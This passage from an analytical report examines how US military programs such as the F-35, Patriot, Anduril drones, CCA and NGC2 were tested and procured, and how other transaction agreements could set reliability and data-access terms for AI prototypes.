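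The F-35 completed its initial operational test in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed had been producing the jets for years, in fifteen lots, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an article by DOT&E, the independent test office. The program obeyed the law against moving beyond low-rate production before the test, but the law did little to limit how many jets the military bought in the meantime.

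GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that the original development program is more than a decade behind schedule. GAO had earlier identified inadequate knowledge about the design and concurrency, the overlap between development and production, as major causes of the program's delays and rising costs.

The same overlap has caused problems for an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, which gives the jet new computers, more memory and new cockpit displays. Lockheed planned to deliver the first TR-3 jets in July 2023, but the software did not work properly on the new hardware. The military services refused to accept the jets for a year, and Lockheed parked them. In July 2024 the services began taking them with reduced software that was usable for training but lacked some combat functions that older F-35s already had.

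By the end of September 2025, Lockheed had delivered 158 F-35s in the TR-3 configuration, but the US services had received none ready for combat. Nobody had completed a dedicated operational test of the configuration, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The program had produced two TR-3 software versions for the field and judged both unsuitable for operational testing. The government bore most of the cost of the delay. The Edge Singapore reported that the Pentagon was absorbing $1.14 billion in extra costs on an upgrade first priced at $712 million in 2018.

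Older F-35s also had software problems. The program planned three iterations of software version 30R08 but needed at least 13. The previous two versions each took 13 months from first test flight to release, but 30R08 was still unreleased after more than 45 months. The operational testers stopped testing it in February 2024 because of critical faults and poor stability, and resumed limited testing that October.

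During fiscal year 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Retraining an AI model can also break functions that worked before.

Some planned tests did not take place, despite a large budget and an approved plan. The test team needs eight fully equipped jets for most missions and has to plan for 12 because some will be out of service. Funding and contracting delays made it difficult to have even eight available. The team also conducted only three of the nine cybersecurity tests scheduled for the year, mainly because it had lost staff, but also because of the program office's funding priorities. Simulation could help, but officials do not expect to finish validating the simulator's model of 30R08 until fiscal year 2027.

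Financial incentives did not reliably produce good performance either. In recent years the program paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve on-time delivery. GAO found that Lockheed could earn part of a delivery fee on a jet that was up to 60 days late. In 2024 all 110 jets Lockheed delivered were late, by an average of 238 days.

Another set of fees was meant to increase the share of time that jets could perform all their missions and to improve the supply of parts. The program office paid Lockheed more than $114 million of these fees from 2020 through 2023, although both measures generally stagnated or got worse, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). In 19 of 39 performance periods, the office and Lockheed raised the recorded mission-capable rate to allow for problems outside the company's control, such as delays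 caused by the services. These adjustments qualified Lockheed for higher payments. Some allowance is fair, since a company should not lose money because its customer was late. But a fee for an AI system's accuracy would invite similar arguments over which errors should count, so testers would need to settle the rules before seeing the results.

F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them, so the official reliability figures overstate the software's stability.

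### Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003

When US-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003, the Patriot air defense system was the product of long, conventional procurement and had been in service since the 1980s. Its software classified radar tracks using rules that people had written, so its mistakes are evidence about automation, not machine learning. The available findings show how a mature, heavily funded system can fail in conditions for which its designers and trainers had not prepared it, but they do not identify the type of contract as a cause.

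Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Defense Science Board (2005) counted eight successes and one probable success. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three crew members. In another incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which then bombed a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

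The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the loss of the Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22, 2003. As the jet started to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types of such missiles in use around the world. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower, to fit the known threat from Iraq.

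A second safeguard, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have revealed the mistake. The Patriot battery sent a coded electronic query, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry found that this made the accident more likely.

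The battery also had little information from other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had to reach their headquarters by radio through another battery. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little instruction in recognizing false alarms. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

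The process therefore included a human decision, but this provided little independent protection because the crew saw the situation mainly through the same system they were supposed to check. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, by contrast, there were nine missile engagements amid about 41,000 coalition flights.

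That imbalance made even a tiny error rate dangerous. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, yet two of the eleven targets in these engagements (18%) were friendly. Flights are only a rough measure of exposure, because some never came near a Patriot and others passed several batteries. Even so, it would have been hard to rule out this risk by testing alone. By the earlier formula for failure-free trials, showing with 95% confidence that the system would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,500 flights would take about 61,400 independent, representative flights without a mistake, about one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

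Simulation could supply more cases, but only if its designers thought to include a friendly jet with broken IFF descending toward a battery that had lost its normal communications. The inquiry could read the Patriot's classification criteria and recommend narrower ones, but a neural network trained to do the same job would not give investigators an explicit rule to correct.

Testing had exposed one of the weaknesses before the war. The encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a robust fix. The equipment had to work on aircraft and in air defense units from several services and countries, so improving the Patriot alone could not have solved the problem. The board recommended fixing IFF, giving Patriot crews more control over the system's major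 actions, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

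## Products from venture-backed companies

The government paid to develop the F-35 and the Patriot, so its officials set the requirements and could follow the tests from an early stage. A venture-backed company instead builds a product before the military has written a requirement for it, tests it with its own staff, and then offers it for sale, often at a fixed price. Government testers who first see the product when it is finished may know little about how earlier versions failed.

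Most of the public evidence concerns Anduril Industries, which Palmer Luckey founded in 2017. It makes drones, uncrewed jets and Lattice, software that combines data from sensors and controls groups of autonomous vehicles. Journalists have examined Anduril more closely than its rivals, so its record may not be typical.

### How investors' money affects testing

Anduril was worth $250 million in the fall of 2018, according to an early engineer's account in the investing magazine Colossus. In June 2025 it raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion. A year later, *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026) put its value at $61 billion.

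Venture funding lets a company test without waiting for a contract. If a drone crashes on Monday, engineers can change the software and fly again on Tuesday, without asking a program office for funds or amending a test plan. Anduril says more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company has also kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously, at its own expense, to watch its drones in use and update them. *Don't Try To Be Anduril*, from the investor-research site Sacra, attributes much of the company's rise to being able to fund years of such work before military budgets caught up.

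A fixed price adds to the incentive to repair faults early, because the company keeps any savings on later rework. But investors' returns depend on growing sales, and a company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money. A signed contract or an impressive demonstration helps it raise money, and a published failure makes that harder. In October 2025, Reuters reported that an Army official had found serious security faults in a command system that Anduril was building with Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir's shares closed 7.5% lower that day, according to The Sunday Guardian, although Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. A one-day fall can have several causes, but the episode shows why a company might want to keep test results private. Anduril is not publicly traded, but its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, has talked to Semafor about plans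 for a stock offering.

Demonstrations that a company runs itself are weak evidence of reliability because the company can choose which attempts to show. If a drone completes its mission on half of its flights, a company that flies it five times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of getting at least one success to release on video. A drone that never fails would produce the same video. If the buyer instead chooses one flight in advance, the unreliable drone has a 50% chance of failing on it. Testers therefore need to know how many attempts the company made, which ones it counted as failures and whether it changed the design between attempts.

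Traditional prime contractors sometimes take the same risk. Northrop Grumman financed its own drone for an Air Force competition and lost, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026). A company of that size can cover the loss with income from other programs, while a young company may need the next sale to survive.

### What the buyer may inspect

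A company that paid for development usually controls the development records. Long-standing Pentagon rules require officials to buy commercial software under the license the company offers its other customers, unless that license conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet users' needs. Such a license normally covers use of the finished program and rarely includes the source code. Ordinary customers have no reason to ask for the training data or the company's test logs. The rules also generally bar officials from demanding technical information that the company does not customarily give the public, except documentation of changes the government paid for. Commercial AI laboratories can sell language models to the military on similar terms.

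A weapon with no civilian market may not qualify as commercial. Even then, the government has narrower rights to software and technical data developed with private money. Officials can generally use this material inside the government, but they cannot freely share it with an outside laboratory or a rival company that might find faults in it.

A buyer can get much better access to test data by writing the tests into the contract. The Pentagon's standard clause for noncommercial technical data gives the government unlimited rights to test data that a company produces for the contract, if the contract lists the test as part of the work. For example, if a drone crashes in a test that the contract requires, the government can claim the data, but it may never learn that the drone also crashed on an identical flight a year before the sale.

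AI testers need the company's training data, and they need its test logs to count the attempts that preceded a successful demonstration. Without source code, they have to look for security flaws from the outside. Officials can negotiate for any of these, and they have the most leverage before they sign a contract, while other companies are still competing for it. The company has legitimate reasons to resist, since its training data may be its most valuable asset or may belong partly to other customers.

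### Anduril's drones in trials and in Ukraine

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry out surveillance or attacks, over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground, and soon afterwards a second Altius spiraled to earth in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* takes these details from an Air Force test summary and also draws on interviews with more than a dozen people, including former Anduril employees, military officials and people working with drones in Ukraine.

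Shannon Prior, a spokesperson for Anduril, called the failures "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. Prior said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results for those flights, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Flight hours alone do not establish a failure rate, because drones that crashed at the end of every ten-hour flight would still accumulate 2,000 hours over 200 flights.

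Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost drones, which resemble small helicopters, to Ukraine early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the time. Anduril redesigned the drone using Ukrainian feedback and delivered the new version, Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. Anduril says Ghost X later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government tests of electronic warfare.

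Anduril also sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. Soldiers in the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024, according to *Anduril’s autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The company acknowledged that Altius and Ghost had struggled early in the war, when heavy jamming left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent.

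Other customers kept buying Altius drones. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to supply them to Ukraine, and its defense ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Both accounts could be true, because drones over the Black Sea may face different terrain and jamming from those the SBU flew at the front. Ukraine's armed forces keep weapon performance secret, so outsiders can't verify either account.

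In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed, and soldiers used Ghost X again in the exercise. A spokesperson for the Army's 10th Mountain Division praised the drone's performance in several climates but said it needed better power management in extreme cold. One of the division's brigades logged nearly 400 sorties, according to Chomsky. By the formula for failure-free trials, 400 independent flights without a crash would support a reliability of about 99%. But Anduril published the number of flights without the number of crashes, and it may have changed the drone between flights.

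Some of Anduril's other accidents have little to do with AI. A test of Anvil, its system for stopping hostile drones, caused a 22-acre fire in Oregon, and in July 2026 a rocket motor exploded at the company's test site in Mississippi. Anduril called the explosion routine, while insiders told Popa that the rocket schedule was slipping.

### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Although stopping is often the safest response to a software fault on land, a boat that stops will drift. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* put the number of idled boats at more than a dozen. Sailors and other personnel worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the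 next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

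Other companies' boats also failed that summer. In a July test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The boats came from Saronic, a venture-backed company worth $4 billion, and its competitor BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea vessel had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

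A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an established defense contractor that supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

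A company testing alone could easily miss this kind of fault. If one company builds the hull and another writes the autonomy software, each product can pass its own maker's tests and still fail when the two are connected. The government events where the boats failed tested the products together, which none of the companies could do by itself. But before the results were in, the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month.

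### Whether fielding waited for the fixes

Anduril has responded to its critics by saying that "we do fail … a lot" and that good systems come from frequent failure. It compares its crashes to the explosions of SpaceX's Starship rocket. The comparison is partly fair, because a crash on a test range teaches engineers something at little risk to troops, and a company whose prototypes never fail is probably testing them too gently. But nobody depended on the rockets SpaceX lost. For a military product, the argument holds only if the buyer learns about the failures and troops do not rely on the system until a repaired version has passed a test.

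Government staff saw the failures at Eglin and in the Navy exercises and wrote reports about them, but the public and much of Congress had to rely on journalists who obtained those reports. Foreign customers may be no better informed. Taiwan's army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, but buying a drone does not entitle a foreign army to read the US Air Force's test summaries.

Anduril has begun to publish some of its failures. After Reuters asked for comment, the company described several in a blog post, and that month it released a video of its new Omen drone crashing. These disclosures are welcome, but the company decides which failures to include. The leaks have the opposite bias. Schimpf suggested to Semafor that established contractors were trying to knock Anduril down and would "fight dirty". Air Force testers and Navy sailors wrote the underlying reports, but a rival could have picked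 out the worst ones to spread, so only a complete count of trials and failures would show how reliable the products are.

Anduril has a mixed record of resolving problems before its drones are used. During one Altius trial, routine checks at another site found a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Anduril paused the demonstration, fixed the fault, and flew the drone two days later. In Ukraine, Ghost and Altius drones reached soldiers before the company knew whether the drones could cope with Russian jamming. Ukraine was fighting for survival, so its soldiers may have been better off with unproven drones than without them.

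On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. Officials would have prepared the order well before the crash, so they did not use what the Pentagon learned that day. The drones were not necessarily going to combat units, because the order was part of a contract for testing, training and support.

Anduril also cites the view that giving troops an "85 percent solution" now beats a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether it does depends on what the missing 15 percent is. Soldiers can plan around a drone's short range, but they can plan around a drone that loses its way when an enemy jams it only if somebody has tested it under jamming and told them. Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet*, a newsletter article, argues that the debate over individual failures has distracted from the company's incentives.

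### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, allows a comparison between Anduril and an older company. In 2024 the Air Force chose two companies, Anduril and General Atomics, to build prototypes. General Atomics is privately held and has built military drones for decades. The dates below come from Janes and from Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production for U.S. Air Force*.

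| | General Atomics FQ-42 | Anduril FQ-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground tests | May 2025 | April 2025 |
| First flight | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| Production contract | June 2026 | June 2026 |

Anduril flew second because it wanted its jet to fly semiautonomously from the start. The company said this would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process, as Losey reported in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (2025). The approach tests the autonomy software and the aircraft together sooner, but engineers lose the chance to find airframe problems while a remote pilot flies the aircraft, before the software adds other possible causes of a fault.

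In April 2026 a General Atomics prototype crashed, despite the company's long experience with drones. The company's president traced the fault to a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The crash does not show that Anduril's jet is safer, because a single crash would have been just as likely to happen to either company if both designs had flown equally often at equal risk. Anduril also had an engine damaged during a ground test.

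On June 17, 2026, about two months after the crash, the Air Force gave both companies production contracts. It plans to buy at least 150 aircraft from them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. GovConWire reported that the awards came four months early. Anduril described its path from prototype to production as the fastest for a fighter in more than 50 years.

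The Air Force had not yet chosen the main software that would fly the missions. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were competing to supply it, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Buying the software separately from the aircraft lets the Air Force replace weak software without replacing the aircraft. But each new pairing of the two needs new tests, because software that performs well in one aircraft may perform worse with another's sensors and handling.

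In July 2026 Anduril's jet found and targeted a simulated threat and launched a missile under human supervision, according to *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database. By September the jet had flown alongside F-35s, but Anduril was still working toward demonstrating true teamwork between crewed and uncrewed jets, as Newdick reported in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (2026). The Air Force therefore ordered the jet before Anduril had demonstrated the teamwork the jet was designed for.

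The same overlap of testing and production caused problems for the F-35. *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production* (Trevithick, 2026) called CCA "still a high-risk program". The Air Force has limited the risk somewhat. Anduril's contract starts with a group of aircraft for further testing and leaves most purchases for later, according to Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to Production* (2026).

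The two companies had the same buyer and mission and nearly the same schedule, so these cannot explain differences between their results. But their aircraft designs and levels of experience differ, and General Atomics is not a traditional prime working on a cost-plus contract. In *U.S Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA* (2026), General Atomics too credited its success partly to years of investment. The program is better evidence of how the Air Force's haste affects testing than of how venture financing does.

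### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) project has compared a team led by Anduril with one led by Lockheed Martin, a traditional prime contractor. NGC2 is meant to give commanders a shared picture of the battlefield and AI tools for making decisions. It has four layers: radios and satellite links, computers, shared data, and applications. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army signed other transaction agreements with both teams and used the software pathway for every layer except the radios and satellite links.

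The comparison is uneven. Anduril's $100 million agreement covered all four layers for the 4th Infantry Division, and its team included Palantir and Microsoft, according to DefenseScoop. Lockheed's covered only the data layer. Its software ran on equipment the 25th Infantry Division already had from an earlier upgrade, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*. Anduril had also worked on the project before the award. A difference in results could come from the amount of new equipment, the type of division or Anduril's head start, as well as how the companies finance their work.

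Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. Zach Kramer, an Anduril manager, said the company was releasing the system and improving it in steps instead of waiting for a perfect one, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, reviewed the prototype's security and wrote in a memo of September 5, 2025, that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetectable access to it. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity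 flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

Chiulli blamed the process as well as the software. The memo, quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, described an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" with no real oversight. This criticism also applies to the Army, because its officials had some control over what went into the prototype.

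Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. According to The Sunday Guardian, Garciga later said that the teams had fixed most of them within days or weeks, although one application still had open problems. The F-35 program takes much longer to repair its software, but correcting a combat jet is much harder than adding access controls to a prototype.

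The episode supports the case for failing early, because a government official with access to the system found the flaws before the Army gave it to more divisions. At first, the public heard only about the successes. Anduril published an article on September 30 about soldiers firing 26 howitzer missions with the system, and the memo became public a few days later, when reporters obtained it. The published accounts do not date the individual fixes, so it is unclear whether they were made before the live firing. Chiulli's memo covered only the Anduril-led prototype, so it does not show whether Lockheed's was more secure.

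By August 2026, Army officials said that every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers used it. Army Cyber Command had tested the system's defenses over the previous year. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that in one recent trial, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These measures address many of the memo's complaints, but they protect the software from intruders and do not show whether the AI tools give good advice.

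The Army has also had its own testers evaluate the prototypes. After an event in early 2026, the Army Test and Evaluation Command concluded that the 4th Infantry Division's communications were resilient, though the event had not stressed them to full capacity. The command planned to examine later how the system coped with disrupted connections, which are likely in any war with a capable enemy.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer for the whole service. It placed the order under an existing agreement that lets it buy up to $20 billion of Anduril's products over ten years. Lockheed will still lead the system's rollout in the 25th Infantry Division, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). DVIDS, the military's media service, reported that the Army based the decision on ten months of events with both divisions.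 But the Army made the decision a month before the last test in the series.

About 10,000 soldiers took part in that test, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert. They liked the real-time tracking of friendly forces and some of the AI applications. But equipment overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water, and some kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

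General Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, welcomed the failures and said the Army would abandon products that did not perform as advertised, but officials named none. They announced that the core of the system would go next to I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, and then to other divisions. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an official argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than moving too fast. Officials and vendors expect the next units to adopt the system more quickly than the first two divisions did, so those units will have less time to learn what fails in their own climate and with their own equipment.

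## Other transaction agreements

The Army bought both NGC2 prototypes through other transaction agreements (OTAs), and the Pentagon used the same authority for its 2025 deals with AI laboratories, worth up to $200 million each. The parties to an OTA can agree on demanding tests or almost none. Once a company has successfully completed its prototype, the Pentagon can give it a production award without a new competition. Because the agreement defines success, terms set before development starts can determine how much evidence the military has when it begins to buy in quantity.

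### From prototype to production

Congress let the Pentagon use OTAs for research in 1989 and for prototypes a few years later, according to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the meaning of "prototype" is broad enough to include a new military use of commercial technology, so a trial of a language model can qualify, as can a new missile.

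To sign a prototype OTA, officials must meet at least one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part "to a significant extent."
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive determines in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

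None of these conditions concerns testing. A traditional prime can also qualify by giving a nontraditional subcontractor an important part of the work. GAO found that about 94% of OTA money in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that reported significant nontraditional participation, but the Pentagon does not know how much of that money reached the nontraditional companies.

Officials are supposed to choose participants competitively where practicable. They then negotiate with the participants from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper." Under an OTA, officials and a company can revise draft terms together, whereas the rules for a standard contract competition generally restrict direct talks with bidders.

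Large agreements need higher-level approval. If the prototype will cost more than $100 million, a senior contracting official must state in writing that an OTA is essential to its success. Above $500 million, an even more senior official must find the OTA essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress's defense committees must receive 30 days' notice.

The production award can be another OTA or a standard contract. The department can skip a new competition if it chose the participants competitively and they "successfully completed" the prototype. Since late 2022, officials have not had to announce in the original solicitation that production might follow, although the Pentagon's guide still recommends doing so. A company that passes up a small prototype competition may therefore be giving up a chance at a much larger production order.

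A bill called the FoRGED Act proposed letting the department award production OTAs without a prototype. Contracting officials told GAO that this would require careful vetting, because there would be no prototyping phase to show whether the key technologies were adequate. The law still requires a completed prototype, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, updated in September 2026. Congress has loosened a separate rule on follow-on production contracts, which used to cover only "innovative" commercial products and services but now covers all of them, according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

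### What counts as success

The law does not define "successfully completed." According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, each prototype OTA must state its own conditions for success. The department can also declare success before the project ends, so that it can put a useful part into production while the company finishes the rest. For example, it could start buying a drone's vehicle-recognition software while the company was still trying to make the software work in snow.

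A Department of Defense (2022) rule makes the official in charge of the OTA responsible for confirming that the project qualifies for a follow-on contract. During the rulemaking, a commenter asked the department what "successful completion" meant. In practice, the official checks whether the company did what the agreement required, which may be little evidence of whether the system would work in combat.

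Suppose an agreement defines success as completing two demonstration missions. A system that works on 70% of missions has a 49% chance of passing. If the agreement instead requires 59 independent missions without a failure, the same system has less than one chance in a billion. The law would treat a company that met either definition as having successfully completed its prototype.

Another section of the U.S. Code lets a service's acquisition executive select certain prototypes for production without competition, but only after a demonstration "in a relevant environment." The section on prototype OTAs does not require such a demonstration.

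A program that uses an OTA must still complete the tests its acquisition pathway requires. A weak definition of success therefore does the most harm when the pathway requires few tests or the project is not on a pathway.

### Protections that an OTA has to write in

Standard contracts come with clauses accumulated over decades, whereas OTA negotiators must decide which protections to include. The table compares a typical standard contract for a noncommercial product with an OTA.

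| Subject | Standard contract | What the OTA has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cost records | Many large contracts require standardized accounting and certified cost data | Which records the company keeps, and whether auditors can see what it spent on testing |
| Inspection | The government can inspect and test the product before accepting it, and can require repairs | Who inspects, when, and what happens after a failure |
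| Data rights | Standard clauses base the government's rights largely on who paid for the work | Who may use the test data, software and trained model, and when the company delivers them |
| Access for tests | Inspection rights usually extend to the company's premises, but may not cover a model on its servers | A working copy or secure connection for testers, and the company's technical help |
| Termination | The government can end the contract on its own, and the company generally cannot | Whether the company can withdraw, and what it must hand over if it does |

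Officials told GAO that some OTAs let a company withdraw without the government's consent. If the product is a model running on the company's servers, the company could withdraw partway through a series of tests and end the government's access to the system.

The law generally requires an agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million to let the Government Accountability Office examine the participants' records. The requirement does not apply to a company that, in the past year, has signed no other agreement giving the government audit access, which exempts many newcomers. The agency can also waive it by notifying Congress. Where the requirement applies, it helps auditors trace spending but does not give testers access to a model.

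Standard contracts are losing some of their protections too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to limit the Federal Acquisition Regulation to provisions that are required by law or otherwise necessary. Congress has since raised the threshold for the cost accounting standards to $35 million, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes*. Most standard clauses were written for hardware and ordinary software, so even a buyer who uses all of them would have to add terms for testing a machine-learning model.

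### Terms for an AI prototype

Suppose the Army wants software that finds vehicles in drone images. In plain words, the agreement could include these terms:

- The government will collect and label its own test images and keep them from the company. The company will describe its training data in enough detail for testers to check for overlap.
- The software must find at least 95% of vehicles in each of six listed conditions, such as night, snow and smoke, without exceeding an agreed rate of false alarms. Before testing begins, the testers will fix the number of trials and how many failures they will allow.
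- The software will log its version, its inputs and outputs, and what the operator did in response. The government may keep these logs and share them with any tester it chooses.
- The company will give 14 days' notice before changing the model or any setting that affects its answers. Troops will not use the new version until it passes the tests that the government selects, at a price per retest agreed in advance.
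- The company will have successfully completed the prototype when one identified version has met every threshold and a government tester from outside the program office has confirmed the results in writing. Any production award will cover only that version and later ones that pass the same tests.

The separate thresholds are necessary because an average can hide a serious weakness. If the software finds 99% of vehicles in clear weather but only 60% in snow, and 5% of the test cases involve snow, it will find about 97% overall. It would pass a single 95% threshold even though it would miss two in five vehicles for an Arctic unit operating in snow.

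The agreement must also set the number of trials carefully. By the earlier formula, showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, or 354 across all six conditions. But software that was 99% reliable in every condition would have only about a 3% chance of passing all 354, so the test would reject nearly every good product. Allowing up to four failures in 181 trials per condition supports the same claim and gives the good software about an 80% chance of passing in all six conditions, but it raises the total to 1,086 trials. That many trials would be manageable with stored images but not with missile launches, so an agreement for a missile would need fewer conditions, more simulation or a lower level of confidence.

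A company could reasonably object to some of these terms. If it never sees the test images, it may not learn why its software failed. The government could give it a separate set of similar images, as the Pentagon's testing manual suggests. A 14-day wait could also leave a security hole open, so the agreement might let the company install urgent fixes at once and have the government test them right afterwards. The terms are hardest to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish to receive new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Because the two weeks' notice would count toward those 30 days, testers would have to automate most of the retesting to keep up.

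### GAO's study of 2025

GAO's September 2025 study is the best public account of how the Pentagon uses OTAs, but it did not measure whether they lead to better or worse testing. GAO analyzed spending records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and examined 18 weapon efforts that used prototype OTAs: eight in Army air and missile defense, four in Army long-range artillery and missiles, and six in space. Its auditors read acquisition strategies and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. GAO did not choose the 18 efforts as a representative sample, and most were large hardware projects, so the findings from them may not apply to AI software.

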